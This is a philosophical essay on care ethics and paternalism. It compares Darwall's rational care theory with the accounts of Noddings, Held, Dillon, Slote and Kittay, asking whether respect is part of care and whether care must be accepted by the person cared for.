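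Darwall suspects that much of the appeal of counting preferences in public policy also comes from respect. Early utilitarians wanted to make people happy, and most of them equated happiness with pleasure. Later ones often wanted to satisfy people's preferences instead. Darwall conjectures that they changed less because they had a new idea of what benefits people than because they thought people are entitled to a kind of vote on what concerns them. If so, preferences matter to policy because we owe people respect, and calling preferences welfare is confusing.

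Darwall says in the earlier book that a grown child's wishes have "independent weight". In the essay he says that the daughter's wishes should have intrinsic weight, and then adds that they should govern, which is a stronger claim. On Groll's account, Bob's doctor disrespected him even though the doctor gave his refusal of the feeding tube a lot of weight and found that it tipped the balance. Darwall needs the claim that the daughter's wishes govern, at least for matters like an adult's diet, because otherwise her parents could give her protest its due weight and carry on nagging.

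### Can we recognise care without knowing what welfare is?

Darwall's definition of welfare seems circular, because it explains a person's good through care, and most people would explain care as concern for a person's good. Darwall agrees that he can't define care that way, but replies that he needs no definition if care is a natural psychological kind. We could then refer to care before we could define it, as people could refer to gold before they knew any chemistry. He cites psychological research on empathy and sympathy, which he takes to show that humans normally have a distinct mechanism of sympathetic concern.

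He also points to an asymmetry. We explain a man's wish for his friend to do well by saying that he cares about him, but we never explain his caring by that wish. This is good evidence that care is more than a desire for someone's welfare, but weaker evidence that we could recognise care without any idea of welfare. If someone is warm and attentive towards you but doesn't mind whether you come to harm, hardly anyone would call that care. If minding about harm is part of what "care" means, the definition of welfare is circular, and if it isn't, this person might really care for you.

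Darwall's best answer may be to accept some circularity. He could say that we understand care and welfare together, and that learning how they are connected is still informative. But that would be less ambitious than a definition. The philosopher Connie Rosati calls the theory rich and appealing but denies that it provides an analysis of welfare. James Griffin, in *Darwall on Welfare as Rational Care* (2006), is unsure whether words like "interest", "well-being" and "benefit" express a single notion.

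Darwall's view also seems to get the order of explanation wrong. I should want my friend to recover because recovery would be good for him, but on Darwall's view, to be good for him is to be what one should want for his sake. Darwall raises this objection himself, using a comparison with belief. We ought to believe what is true, but "true" doesn't mean "what we ought to believe", so it is unclear why "good for him" should mean "what we ought to want for him".

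His reply concerns a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold only 12. Two of his friends might agree on every other fact about him and still disagree about whether the illusion does him any good. By contrast, two people who agree that it is raining can't disagree about whether it is true that it is raining. So welfare, unlike truth, is a concept about what ought to be. Darwall sees no better candidate for what the friends disagree about than whether to want the illusion for the novelist's sake.

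Darwall seems right that welfare is this kind of concept. It doesn't follow that it is the one he names, because one fact about what ought to be can explain another. The injustice of a punishment, for example, explains why we ought to protest against it. Similarly, the friends might disagree about what to want for the novelist because they disagree about whether the illusion is good for him. Darwall could reply that the reasons for wanting a friend to recover are ordinary facts, such as that he would be able to breathe without pain, and that calling recovery good for him only sums them up. The disagreement depends on whether "good for him" adds a reason of its own, which the novelist's case doesn't settle.

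The phrase "for her sake" raises a further difficulty. Suppose the mother dies and her sister keeps the campaign going for her sake. A clean river might well be what the sister ought to want for the mother's sake, but it is hard to believe that it makes the dead woman's life go better. Darwall observes that people also use the phrase when they act out of respect, and he could say that the sister is now honouring what the mother valued. But then we must be able to tell care from respect before we can apply the definition.

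Darwall's objection to the parents who push broccoli on their child doesn't depend on his definition of a person's good. It requires only that what benefits a person can differ from what she wants, and several other theories of welfare also support that premise.

### Do two attitudes only restate the conflict?

In *The Space Between Second-Personal Respect and Rational Care*, Camillia Kong (2015) objects that, on Darwall's account, people's psychological competence determines whether we should respond to them with respect or with care.

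Kong describes a wife whose husband has taken up increasingly extreme sports. She resents the time and money he spends on them and fears for his life. She can ask him to stop, but she can't force him. If their 15-year-old son did the same, she would have the same mixed motives, but she could stop him. The difference, Kong argues, is that the son hasn't reached the level of competence at which respect takes priority. Whose judgement should prevail then depends on who is competent, and somebody other than the person concerned will usually decide that.

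Kong traces the problem to Darwall's idea of dignity. Sometimes he writes as if everybody has dignity and nobody can bestow it or take it away. Elsewhere he describes it as the standing of equals who can make claims on one another and answer for their own conduct, which seems to leave out people with severe mental disabilities. He allows trustees to make claims for people who can't, but Kong doubts that his theory justifies this. She tests the theory against the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales. The Act presumes that people can decide for themselves and requires their capacity to be assessed separately for each decision. Even when others have to decide for someone, it encourages them to involve that person and consider their feelings and values. Kong wants to base respect on a broad idea of human flourishing, so that we would owe people respect even while deciding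 for them.

Darwall's 2006 essay contains the beginnings of a reply, mostly in its notes. He concedes there that his claim about respect is too crude, because we owe respect to children, people with mental disabilities and animals, including respect for their wishes. He also says that parents can help a child acquire the standing to make claims by treating her as if she already had it. That makes the change from toddler to adult more gradual. But a parent who consults a four-year-old only to train her is still acting for her good, and Kong asks for something the child can claim now.

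Kong also thinks that, on Darwall's account, nobody can take the standpoints of care and respect at once. This seems too strong. The daughter's parents can hope, out of care, that she will eat better, and leave the decision to her out of respect. They can even tell her what they hope, since Darwall distinguishes advice, which addresses what a person believes about her reasons, from a demand on what she does. He objects to their urging her after she has protested, which goes beyond offering an opinion.

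Other philosophers want to connect the two attitudes more closely. *Love and Respect as Moral Attitudes and Practices of Recognition*, for instance, starts from the idea that respect and love may both be ways of recognising somebody's status as a person. Merritt uses an example from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, in which a mother-in-law treats her son's wife with perfect manners but privately finds her common and childish. Suspecting herself of jealousy and some snobbery, the mother-in-law tries to look again, and comes to see the younger woman as spontaneous and refreshingly simple. Murdoch calls this attention, and describes it as seeing someone "justly or lovingly", as if the two went together.

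Attention of this kind could improve both care and respect. The younger woman had no obvious complaint about how her mother-in-law had treated her, yet something was wrong with how the older woman saw her. But even if parents see their daughter with perfect justice and love, she may refuse to eat what is good for her, and they still have to decide whether her refusal settles the matter.

Darwall therefore makes one part of the Kantian charge harder to escape. Kant holds that forcing a gift on someone doesn't benefit him, but Darwall accepts that the daughter who hides her father's cigarettes may improve his welfare. Her father still has a complaint, and she can't answer it by pointing to good results or good judgement. But Darwall also finds nothing wrong with much of what carers do. To care for someone, they have to judge what is good for her and want it for her sake, even when she disagrees.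 On his account they wrong her when they let that judgement decide something that she has the authority to decide. The mother's sister may think that the campaign is killing the mother and tell her so, but she may not cancel the meetings.

A care ethicist might object that Darwall reaches this result by defining care too narrowly. He treats it as sympathetic concern for a person's welfare, so respect has to come from elsewhere. Engster (2026), in *Does Care Need Completing?*, uses the theory as a standard of good care only after adding attentiveness, responsiveness and respect to it. If those were part of care all along, the parents' fault would be failing to care for their daughter well enough, and Darwall would be wrong to say that care alone can't supply respect.

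## What do Noddings and Held mean by care, and is respect part of it?

Care ethicists disagree about what care is. They often write as though respect were part of it, but one of the best-known lists of care's values does not include respect.

Care ethics grew out of a dispute in psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg held that people mature morally as they learn to reason from more universal principles, and girls scored lower than boys in his studies. In the early 1980s Carol Gilligan replied that his scale recognised only one kind of moral thinking. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, she illustrated this with two children's answers to one of Kohlberg's puzzles, in which a man named Heinz can't afford a drug that would save his wife. Jake thinks Heinz should steal it, because the right to life outweighs the right to property. Amy worries that Heinz will go to prison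 and leave his wife with a new problem, and is confident that the druggist would help if someone explained the situation. Gilligan thought Amy's way of reasoning was as legitimate as Jake's.

Amy expects a conversation to resolve the conflict, and care ethicists still put a lot of trust in conversation. She may well be right that talking would persuade the druggist, but she needs another answer if he listens sympathetically and still says no.

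### Receiving another person

Noddings (1984), in *Caring*, turned this outlook into an ethical theory. She starts from the relation between a person who cares, the "one-caring", and the recipient of that care, the "cared-for". She rejects principles as the main guide to conduct because every principle has exceptions, and people who think they hold a precious principle can easily mistreat those who don't. She also denies that a moral judgement must apply to everyone in similar circumstances, since she thinks the circumstances of two encounters are rarely similar enough. So she can't answer the Kantian charge with a rule that carers must let people make their own decisions. If her carers avoid disrespect, it must be because of how they attend to people.

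Noddings calls this attention "engrossment". An engrossed carer takes in what the other person is feeling without first analysing or judging it. This differs from asking how she would feel in the other person's place, which Noddings regards as projecting oneself into someone else. In the second chapter of *Caring*, Noddings imagines having lunch with a colleague for whom she has never had much regard. He starts to describe his treatment in the wartime navy and how it led him to become a teacher. She knows she would have behaved differently, but for the moment that doesn't matter, because she feels what he says he felt. Her professional opinion of him stays the same, but she will never again be completely without regard for him. In her other main example, a mother hears her baby cry, shares his feeling that something is wrong, and comforts him before she begins to work out what it is.

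The regard that Noddings gains for her colleague resembles respect, because it doesn't depend on his merits. But she gains it because he speaks, in her words, in an "unusually lucid, defenseless" way. If he had told the story badly, she might not have gained that regard, but she would still have owed him respect.

Engrossment leads to what Noddings (2012), in *The caring relation in teaching*, calls "motivational displacement", in which the carer's energy begins to flow towards the other person's needs and objectives. A teacher who has listened to a pupil struggling with a problem finds that she wants him to solve it, much as she would want to finish her own work.

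Engrossment and motivational displacement together seem to leave no room for imposing one's own view. Someone who imposes starts with an idea of what would be good for another person and treats his reluctance as an obstacle. An engrossed carer has set her own evaluations aside, and once her motives shift she is working on the other person's behalf. Noddings also explains how carers go wrong. To make plans, they have to turn what they have received from the person into a problem, leaving out whatever is awkward about him. This does no harm if they keep going back to him. If they don't, Noddings writes, "I now care about a problem instead of a person". The parents in Darwall's broccoli example fit this description fairly well.

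Noddings doesn't go as far as this makes it sound. In *Caring* she writes that her energy flows towards the other person and "perhaps, although not necessarily, toward his ends", and that she does not relinquish herself. She adds in *Caring in Education* that a carer won't always approve of what the other person wants. In *Care Ethics, Caregiving and Global Caring* she asks carers to quiet their own values until they have heard what the other person is going through, which leaves room for those values to return when they decide what to do. Kant's duty of love ties the helper more closely to what the other person wants, since it requires her to take up his permissible ends.

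It is also unclear how a carer can tell whether she has received someone correctly. Noddings answers that receiving isn't a claim to knowledge. If I have a sudden pain in my mouth, I may be wrong that it is toothache, but I can't be wrong that it hurts. She thinks mistakes similarly arise when a carer moves from feeling to assessment. This protects the feeling from doubt, but nobody can act on a feeling without assessing it. The mother has to decide whether the baby is hungry or in pain. By 2012 Noddings puts more weight on accuracy. She warns that people are too quick to say "I know how you feel", and recommends asking questions and reflecting on the answers.

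### Expressed and inferred needs

The carer's judgement matters again in Noddings's account of needs. *Identifying and responding to needs in education* (Noddings, 2005) calls a need "expressed" when it comes from the person who has it, in words or behaviour, and "inferred" when someone else thinks the person has it. A teenager may express a need to learn a craft while his father infers that he needs mathematics and a college degree. Most of what schools teach is based on inferred needs, which educators wrote into the curriculum before they met the pupils.

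Noddings thinks that carers often fail because they act on inferred needs without asking. She describes conscientious teachers who work hard to provide what they believe their pupils need and tell them, "Some day you'll thank me for this!" She calls them "virtue carers" and says they have not established a caring relation, which she thinks requires the cared-for to show somehow that he has received the care. Virtue carers are very similar to the people at whom the Kantian charge is aimed. But Noddings objects that their efforts fail and that the pupils who most need a caring relation suffer, whereas a Kantian would object even if the pupils did thank them.

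Noddings still allows carers to infer needs. Some needs, such as food and safety, are so nearly universal that anyone can infer them. A teacher who insists on every need she infers is authoritarian, while one who gives way at every challenge is permissive. Noddings says that parents and teachers sometimes know what is best. When pupils work only for high marks, for instance, she thinks a teacher may have to play down the need they express and try to restore an interest in learning for its own sake. She defends this by noting that most children express that interest when they start school. The teacher's inference is more respectful because it appeals to something the pupils once wanted, but they are not asking for it now.

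Noddings also gives four criteria for treating a want as a need:

1. The want is fairly stable over time, or it is intense.
2. It is connected to an end that is desirable or at least harmless, and that would be hard to reach without the thing wanted.
3. The people who receive the request have the means to grant it.
4. The person who wants the thing is willing to help bring it about.

A father with failing lungs asks his daughter to buy him cigarettes. His want is stable, she can grant it, and he will gladly pay. The second criterion, which concerns the end his want serves, is harder to apply. If the end is an evening with his friends, it is clearly desirable, and he will insist that the evening would be miserable without a cigarette. If the end is smoking, it is harmful. The daughter has to apply the criteria, but they don't specify which description she should use.

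When expressed and inferred needs conflict, Noddings recommends dialogue in which both people may change their minds. Her example of a parent rethinking an inferred need comes from the end of Sinclair Lewis's novel *Babbitt*. Babbitt has always assumed that his son Ted needs a college degree, but Ted confesses that he would rather be a mechanic. Babbitt listens, admits that he has never done a single thing he wanted to in his whole life, and tells Ted to go ahead. The example is slightly awkward for her, because Babbitt seems to be thinking about his own disappointments as much as about Ted, and so reaches the right answer partly by the projection she warns against.

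Babbitt gives way, so the story doesn't show what a carer should do if the two still disagree after talking. Noddings writes that a teacher and pupil may agree that the pupil can reasonably reject a need the school has assumed, and it is natural for the teacher's agreement to matter when the pupil is twelve. But most of her examples concern infants and schoolchildren, and Darwall's objection applies only once the child has grown up.

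### Held's values and the place of justice

Noddings insists that caring is a relation, but much of her description concerns the carer's state of mind. Virginia Held shifts the emphasis to what happens between people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that she prefers to describe care as a kind of social relation, because describing it as a virtue or disposition risks losing sight of it as work. This rests on the view that relations with others partly make people who they are. According to a passage quoted in infed's *Nel Noddings, the ethics of care and education*, care ethicists, unlike the dominant moral theorists, don't assume that free and equal individuals entered voluntarily into the relations that matter morally. For example, nobody chooses their parents. Held thinks even friendship, which people do choose, would be superficial at best if only self-interest kept the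 friends together.

For Held, care is both a practice and a value. Randall (2018), in *Values in Good Caring Relations*, collects seven values from Held's book *The Ethics of Care* (2006): attentiveness, empathy, mutual concern, sensitivity, responsiveness, taking responsibility and trustworthiness. Held looks at caring that succeeds, in the sense that people survive and flourish, and asks which values it involves. She then uses those values to judge other relations, including political ones. She thinks the people in a relation can be wrong about its worth. A wife may treasure a marriage in which her husband exploits her, and Held can still criticise it. This is an advantage over Noddings, whose carer has fewer ways to find out that something is wrong if both people are content.

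Held accepts that people can judge relations by values of justice, such as fairness and equality, as well as by care. But she regards care as the more basic value, and argues that moral theories based on rights presuppose people who already feel some social connection. Noddings makes the related claim that rights arise out of acknowledged needs. She observes that people sometimes don't want the rights that generous advocates would thrust on them, and would prefer someone to listen.

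So Held could reply to the Kantian charge by placing the right to decide about one's own life under justice. Care would then lead the dying campaigner's sister to want her to rest, while justice would require the sister not to interfere with her meetings. This position is sensible but much the same as Darwall's. To claim more than he does, a care ethicist has to show that respect is part of care.

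Randall points out that Held overlooks two values that other care ethicists list, competence and respect. He takes competence from Joan Tronto, who argues that an incompetent carer leaves the need unmet, and respect from Daniel Engster. He concludes that neither deserves a place of its own. Competence is as useful to a torturer as to a nurse, so it doesn't draw anyone towards caring, and a carer who responds well to someone's needs will already be competent. Randall also removes empathy, sensitivity and taking responsibility, which leaves attentiveness, mutual concern, responsiveness and trustworthiness.

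Randall's argument about respect is more interesting. Engster uses "respect" to mean treating others as worthy of attention, presuming that they can understand and express their needs, and not degrading them. Randall argues that people need not to be degraded. An attentive carer notices that need and a responsive one meets it, so he concludes that good care already includes respect.

This shows that good carers don't humiliate people, but the Kantian charge concerns something stronger than politeness, and Engster himself says he doesn't mean anything as strong as equal recognition. The sister could cancel the meetings so discreetly that nobody feels degraded. Treating respect as a need also runs into Darwall's objection, because even an important need is something for the carer to weigh.

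Randall discusses paternalism under mutual concern. Someone who interferes against another person's will does not seem to be pursuing a shared interest. But a parent who stops a child gorging on sweets need not damage the relation, and Randall advises better communication. He thinks a universal answer would be dubious because so much depends on the details. That is a fair warning about marriages and families, but the person whose life is affected may reasonably want to know who decides while the two are still discussing it.

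### Dillon's care respect

Many philosophers have thought that respect and care require us to see people in different ways. In an essay of the 1980s, Seyla Benhabib distinguished the "generalised other" from the "concrete other". When we respect someone, we see her as a generalised other, a rational being with the same rights and duties as ourselves. When we care for someone, we see her as a concrete other, a person with a particular history, character and set of needs. Benhabib thought that moral philosophers had neglected the concrete other. She called the autonomous self of the tradition from Hobbes to Rawls "disembedded and disembodied" (reported in Keller 1997, *Autonomy, Relationality, and Feminist Ethics*). She was thinking of Hobbes's picture of men springing from the earth like mushrooms.

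Robin Dillon, in *Respect and Care* (1992), proposes a "wedding" of respect and care. She thinks respect is basically a way of paying attention to something because it has worth, and that there are several kinds. Kantians attend to the rational nature that everyone shares, while in "care respect" we attend to the particular person, try to understand her in her own terms, and concern ourselves with how she fares. A doctor may give a frightened patient all the facts courteously and in the right order, as she does with everyone, without noticing that he is too scared to take them in. On Dillon's account, she has respected him in one way but not in another.

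This seems right about the doctor, and it weakens Benhabib's contrast. If people matter as the individuals they are, it would be odd if respecting them required us to ignore everything individual about them. But Dillon argues in the notes to her essay that the concept of respect "does not contain the resources for telling us how to treat ...". Its function is to help us keep in mind the attitude of valuing persons for their own sake, and so to remind us why we should treat them as morality requires.

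The drawback of this modest view is that care respect alone can't settle whether the sister should cancel the meetings. Suppose she fully understands why the river matters to the mother. She will probably be reluctant to interfere, and the mother will be better off for having such a sister. But she might also know that hiding a letter or two would give them another year together. Dillon has to look outside care respect for a moral reason against hiding the letters.

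### Can empathy supply respect for autonomy?

In *Caring versus the Philosophers*, Michael Slote (1999) observes that Noddings and Gilligan leave a somewhat independent role for justice, rights and autonomy, but he argues that caring can be the basis of all morality. He considers someone who could save several members of her family only by killing another. If she simply wanted what was best for the family, it seems she should kill, unless a rule from outside care forbids it. Slote replies that no such rule is necessary, because someone who really loves her relatives will recoil from killing one of them.

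In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy*, Slote applies the same strategy to respect and autonomy, this time using empathy. By empathy he means having another person's feelings aroused in oneself, as when someone else's pain seems to invade us. Roughly, he thinks that to respect a person's autonomy is to treat her with enough empathy for her own point of view. Parents who push a child into the career they once wanted for themselves fail to respect him because they can't see his aims as distinct from their own. Slote could say something similar about the parents with the broccoli, who have thought about their daughter's health but haven't imagined what it is like for her, at forty-five, to have her mother watching what she eats.

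Many cases of disrespect probably involve a failure of empathy, but it is less clear that all of them do. The daughter whose father smokes may feel his longing for a cigarette as keenly as he does, and also feel how frightened he is of dying. She might hide the packet because of that empathy. Slote's comparison with killing doesn't help here, because people recoil from killing those they love, whereas love often leads them to hide cigarettes. Slote could reply that with still more empathy she would feel how angry her father would be at being overruled, and stop. But his anger would then be one more feeling to weigh against his fear, and she would have to use her own judgement to decide between them.

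Noddings also has doubts about relying on empathy. She argues that caring can't be reduced to it, partly because people often read their own feelings into others. She suggests that, instead of treating others as we would want to be treated, we "do unto others as they would have done unto them", as nearly as possible. This principle leaves more of the decision to the other person than Slote's account does, although "as nearly as possible" gives the carer some latitude.

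### When attention intrudes

Close attention can be unwelcome. Daryl Koehn, in *Rethinking Feminist Ethics*, objects that ethical theories built on care, trust and empathy favour the giver's viewpoint over the recipient's. Noddings quotes an eleven-year-old who avoids her teachers because they might see her bruises and feel sorry for her. The girl sometimes behaves badly so that, if they notice the bruises, they will think she deserved them.

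Noddings can reply that her carer does not set out to diagnose people and need not seek intimacy with them, since sometimes a person only needs directions to an office or someone to pass the salt. She can add that a carer who keeps asking after seeing that someone would rather not talk has stopped receiving what he is trying to express. Koehn proposes a more principled kind of dialogue that preserves a critical respect for the other person's view, so she and Noddings disagree less about conversation than about whether it needs principles to govern it.

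Noddings's reply is weaker on hidden needs, which people conceal from others and sometimes from themselves. She counts these as expressed needs because they belong to the person who struggles to express them, but says that a carer needs skill and sensitivity to interpret them. She is surely right about the girl with the bruises, and any teacher who respected the girl's wish to keep them secret would be failing her. Interpreting adults in the same way is dangerous. If a man says that he wants to be left alone and his friend takes this as a sign of how much he needs company, he may have no way to refuse that she will accept.

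### The carer's own autonomy

Other critics worry about how caring affects the carer. Sarah Hoagland objected that Noddings's carer seems to be only a "martyr, servant or slave". Keller reports the more general concern that girls learn to care through an upbringing that curbs their ambitions and teaches them to put other people's goals before their own. Sandra Bartky describes women who come to see the world as the men they love see it, which is uncomfortably close to engrossment. Her most extreme example is the wife of the commandant of Treblinka, an anti-Nazi and a devout Catholic. She knew enough about his activities to be appalled, but she looked after him throughout the war.

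Drawing on Diana Meyers and Victoria Davion, Keller answers that a carer should ask herself whether she could bear to be the sort of person who does this, and whether she can take responsibility for it and keep her self-respect. Davion concludes that carers shouldn't enter or stay in close relationships with people whose principles they find abhorrent, since caring for someone means supporting his projects. Keller observes that this advice suits friends and lovers better than parents and siblings, whom we don't choose and can't entirely leave. But she argues that a carer can still decide how much time and attention to give them.

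Noddings's text offers some support for this answer. Her carer does not relinquish herself and can't excuse herself for what she does, and Noddings warns that parents who live for their children risk losing themselves. Dillon answers more directly that respect is owed to persons, including the carer, so the carer's duty to respect herself limits what she must do for others.

Keeping her own values makes the carer safer, but it also means she can disagree with the person she looks after about what is good for him. Noddings's advice in that case resembles Kant's. The carer may refuse a request she thinks harmful or immoral, provided she responds in a way that keeps the relation going. The daughter may therefore refuse to buy the cigarettes, as long as she doesn't then walk out of the room. Secretly hiding them is different, because Noddings writes in *Caring* that when we must use violence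 or "strategies" on another person, "we are already diminished ethically".

So Noddings has grounds for objecting to the hidden packet, even if the father never finds out. But she thinks the damage is to the daughter, who has fallen short of her ideal of herself as a carer, whereas for Darwall the father is the one with a complaint. Noddings can say that the daughter should feel sorry, and perhaps that she should make things right with her father, but it is harder for her to explain why he was entitled to decide.

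Keller comes closer to an explanation. She worries that a carer will assume she knows what is best for someone and act on it without consulting him. She also describes a friend who helps a woman with a hard decision by suggesting options and imagining how they might turn out. The friend oversteps if she then decides for the woman whether the woman could live with the choice, because she is claiming to know and express the woman's values for her. But Keller bases this limit on Meyers's relational account of autonomy, on which people learn from others how to govern themselves. So a friend could be as engrossed as Noddings asks and still not know when she is overstepping.

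## Is it good care if the person cared for does not accept it?

A carer may not notice that she has overstepped, but the person she looks after can often show her by welcoming or rejecting what she does. Some care ethicists define care so that an act the recipient doesn't accept as care isn't care, or isn't care yet. If they are right, nobody can be paternalistic by caring well, and the Kantian charge applies only to people who wrongly believe they are caring.

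### From response to requirement

In *Caring*, Noddings holds that two people stand in a caring relation if and only if one of them cares for the other and the other recognises it. This recognition need not take the form of thanks. A pupil may simply work harder at a project, and a baby may show no more than what she elsewhere calls "a general glow of well-being". Noddings wants some response because it helps the carer judge her efforts and keeps her going. She observes that mothers whose babies can't respond normally wear themselves out. The carer need not be at fault when a response is missing, since the other person may be paranoid and beyond her reach, but Noddings still describes the caring as only partly actualised.

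In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and "care-receiving", in which the recipient responds. She points out that a carer can identify a need correctly and still meet it badly. An aide who sees that a man is hungry may spoon-feed him when he would much rather feed himself, and she will find out only by watching how he responds.

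Kittay counts Tronto as an ally, but Bennett (2023), in *Degrees of Care*, argues that Tronto makes a weaker claim. Tronto uses the response to judge how well the four phases of care fit together, and she lets other people judge when the recipient can't. In a later book she includes plants and environments among the things that respond to care. Nobody expects these to recognise that someone cares about them, so Tronto can hardly be making recognition a condition of care. On her account, a bad response means that the carer should change something.

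### Kittay's completion of care

Kittay was addressing the many disabled people who dislike the word "care". A literature review, *Politico-Epistemic Tensions Regarding Personal Assistance and Care for People with Disabilities*, reports that disabled people associate it with oppression and devaluation, while feminist theorists see it as a source of visibility and political commitment. The philosopher Anita Silvers, quoted in van der Weele's *Four paradigm cases of dependency in care relations* (2021), believed that the structure of caring relationships "invites the marginalization" of the dependent person. Kittay's first answer, in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (2011), was that everybody depends on others at some time, so people without disabilities are only "temporarily abled". But recognising that dependence is ordinary doesn't stop carers from bossing people about.

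In *Learning from My Daughter* (2019), Kittay argued that good care needs "completion". Care is completed, as Engster defines it, when the person cared for endorses the benefit, explicitly or implicitly. Kittay writes "CARE" in capitals for care in this full moral sense.

Kittay's argument relies on a distinction that Gilbert Ryle drew in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Some verbs, such as "search" and "treat", describe what a person is trying to do. Others, such as "find" and "cure", also imply that the person succeeded. You can search diligently for your keys, but it makes no sense to say that you found them diligently. Kittay thinks that "care" belongs with "find" and "cure". Suppose someone means to water a plant but pours vinegar on it by mistake and kills it. Kittay expects most people to agree that this person hasn't cared for the plant, despite intending to.

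A person, unlike a table being repaired, has her own point of view, so Kittay concludes that care for her succeeds only if she takes it up as care. Someone whose efforts nobody takes up may deserve praise for altruism or even heroism, but not for being a good carer. This doesn't oblige carers to do whatever people ask, because Kittay also holds that a carer must refuse to take part in anything she knows to be immoral.

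Kittay's daughter Sesha can't say what she accepts. According to Wilson's *Review of Eva Feder Kittay, Learning from My Daughter*, she has severe cognitive and physical disabilities, doesn't speak, and needs help with almost everything. But endorsement can be implicit. Kittay compares caring to a dance in which the carer leads, the other person takes the cue, and a skilful carer tries something else when one approach fails. In *Disability, dependency, and care*, an interview on the podcast Careful Thinking, Kittay describes Sesha's joy in music. Someone who plays Sesha a piece and sees her delight has good evidence that she has accepted it. Wilson stresses that their role in accepting care makes recipients agents, since care can't fully succeed without them.

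Sesha's joy in music is easy to see, but people who cannot speak may have no way of showing whether they accept other things that carers do for them. Wilson notes that Kittay does not presume to know what it is like to be Sesha. A late chapter of Kittay's book concerns Ashley X, a severely disabled girl whose parents had doctors limit her growth so that it would be easier to look after her at home. If Ashley smiled when her father lifted her, that would show that she liked being carried, but not that she accepted being kept small. *What's in It for the Kid?* similarly warns that well-meant efforts to keep children with severe neurological impairment alive can push the children's own interests aside, and that over time the routines come to seem normal.

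People who refuse care sometimes change their minds. Kittay writes that actions which nobody takes up as care are "not yet care", and the word "yet" seems to allow for later acceptance. Imagine a woman with a high fever who fights off the nurse giving her antibiotics and thanks him three days later. On this reading, his act becomes care when she accepts it. But when he treats her, he can only predict that she will. Noddings's "virtue carers" were also sure that their pupils would thank them some day. If carers may rely on future acceptance, they can overrule a person on their own judgement, as in step 3 of the Kantian charge. If they may not, the nurse must let the feverish woman refuse. Kittay's requirement does at least make him answerable afterwards, because he can't defend the treatment as care if she never accepts it.

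Mintz and Wasserman (2020), in *Caring for People with Disabilities*, praised Kittay's book but doubted her account of the obligations between carer and cared-for. They read her as requiring people to include their carers as participants in all their dealings with others, and thought this a misguided picture of paid care. A man who hires an assistant to help him eat in restaurants may want to talk only to his date, and he can do that while being courteous to the assistant.

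The review, to which Kittay replied, is subtitled *An Ethics of Respect*, as if respect were what her ethics lacked. Her theory contrasts care with paternalism, not with respect. It holds that a carer who overrides someone has failed to care for him, so carers need no separate principle of respect to restrain them. But this doesn't answer the man in the restaurant, who wants to know what he owes his assistant. The title of Kittay's 2014 essay on completion mentions "a duty to receive care graciously". The requirement that a recipient take up care for it to succeed was supposed to protect him from unwanted help. If care does depend on his taking it up, though, refusing help spoils the carer's work, and he may feel obliged to accept it.

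### Does care come in degrees?

Bennett rejects what he calls the recognition claim, that A has cared for B if and only if B recognises A's actions as caring. He agrees that a doctor hasn't cured a patient who is still ill. But if doctors clear up pneumonia in a man who never wakes from a coma, they have cured him of it without his knowing. If "care" works like "cure", people can also care for someone who never notices. Bennett adds that a cure removes the need for treatment, whereas care usually has no end point.

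He also thinks that the vinegar example works only for plants. Unlike a plant, a person may be glad that someone tried, even if she knows that the attempt will fail, as Kittay herself says. Recognition can also mislead the carer about whether the care was good. Noddings describes people who don't feel cared for but respond as if they did, which she calls "ethical heroism".

Bennett proposes that care comes in degrees. Some acts are care, some are good care, and some are optimal care, in which the carer does all that the situation allows. Recognition still matters, but an act can be care without it.

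The coma example is convincing, but Bennett's recognition claim is stronger than what Noddings and Kittay hold. His "if and only if" makes recognition sufficient as well as necessary. Noddings also requires the carer to really care. Kittay says that care without uptake is not yet CARE, which makes uptake necessary, but she doesn't say it is sufficient. So neither of them has to accept that whatever pleases people is care.

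Bennett's proposal also has a drawback. For Kittay, nothing else a nurse does can make up for a patient's refusal. But if acceptance is only one of the things that make care better, a nurse who holds a patient down gently and dresses his wound expertly can claim that her care was good, though not optimal. Bennett could rank acceptance so high that no amount of skill outweighs it, but he defers the question of how to assess degrees of care.

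### Gratitude, refusal and a narrow choice

Engster makes the more damaging criticism that completion doesn't reliably distinguish good care from bad, or even protect people effectively from paternalistic abuse. He would replace it with an objective standard that adds attentiveness, responsiveness and respect to Darwall's rational care theory. Joseph Raz (2006), in *Darwall on Rational Care*, endorses the premise that makes such a standard objective, that a good life for someone is not necessarily the life he thinks is good for him. Three invented cases show what each approach gets right.

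A widow comes home from hospital with a broken hip. Her son moves in, does everything for her and won't let her get up. She has never felt so loved, and she accepts his care gladly. By spring her muscles have wasted and she can't walk to the front door. Kittay can still deny that this was good care, because she holds that the end of care is a person's flourishing. But then the son's fault lies in the damage to his mother's legs, and her gratitude is no evidence of that. On Engster's standard the son cared for her badly, because anyone who cared about her and knew how hips heal would have wanted her up and walking. Bennett can agree, but he needs something like Engster's standard to explain why the care was bad.

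Suppose a man in a nursing home has an infected ulcer on his leg. He understands that he could lose the leg, but he won't let anyone touch it. A nurse asks again each morning. She tries a different hour and sends a colleague he likes better, but he always refuses. By Kittay's requirement, neither of them has yet cared for him, and neither ever will have if he dies still refusing. That seems unjust to them. Etchegaray (2020), in *Souffrance et grande dépendance. Le care à l’épreuve*, argues that an older person's refusal of care doesn't necessarily mean that care has failed, because care never ends vulnerability. Kittay might reply that the man accepts the nurse's visits but refuses the dressing. This is a good answer if he likes seeing her, but not if he wants her to go away.

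The case looks different if a doctor puts a sedative in the man's tea and dresses the leg while he sleeps. Kittay can say directly that this isn't care. But a person who cared about the man should want him to have a clean dressing, so the rational care theory alone doesn't give Engster an objection to the sedative. He has to appeal to respect, or perhaps to responsiveness, if responding to someone includes accepting their refusal.

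Acceptance is harder to judge when the carer has helped to produce it. Suppose a woman with an intellectual disability lives with her brother, who asks her every evening whether she would like television or a jigsaw. She chooses happily, but he has never mentioned the dance class in town, because the drive tires him. *Care and choice architecture* discusses how relatives help adults with intellectual disabilities make everyday decisions. It draws on Kittay and on Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's theory that how someone arranges options affects what people choose. Relatives often have to narrow the options, since an unlimited choice may be no use to the person making it. So the brother can reasonably offer his sister only two things, but he is wrong to choose them for his own convenience, and her cheerful acceptance doesn't show this. A crueller carer could isolate a dependent person until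 she was grateful for very little.

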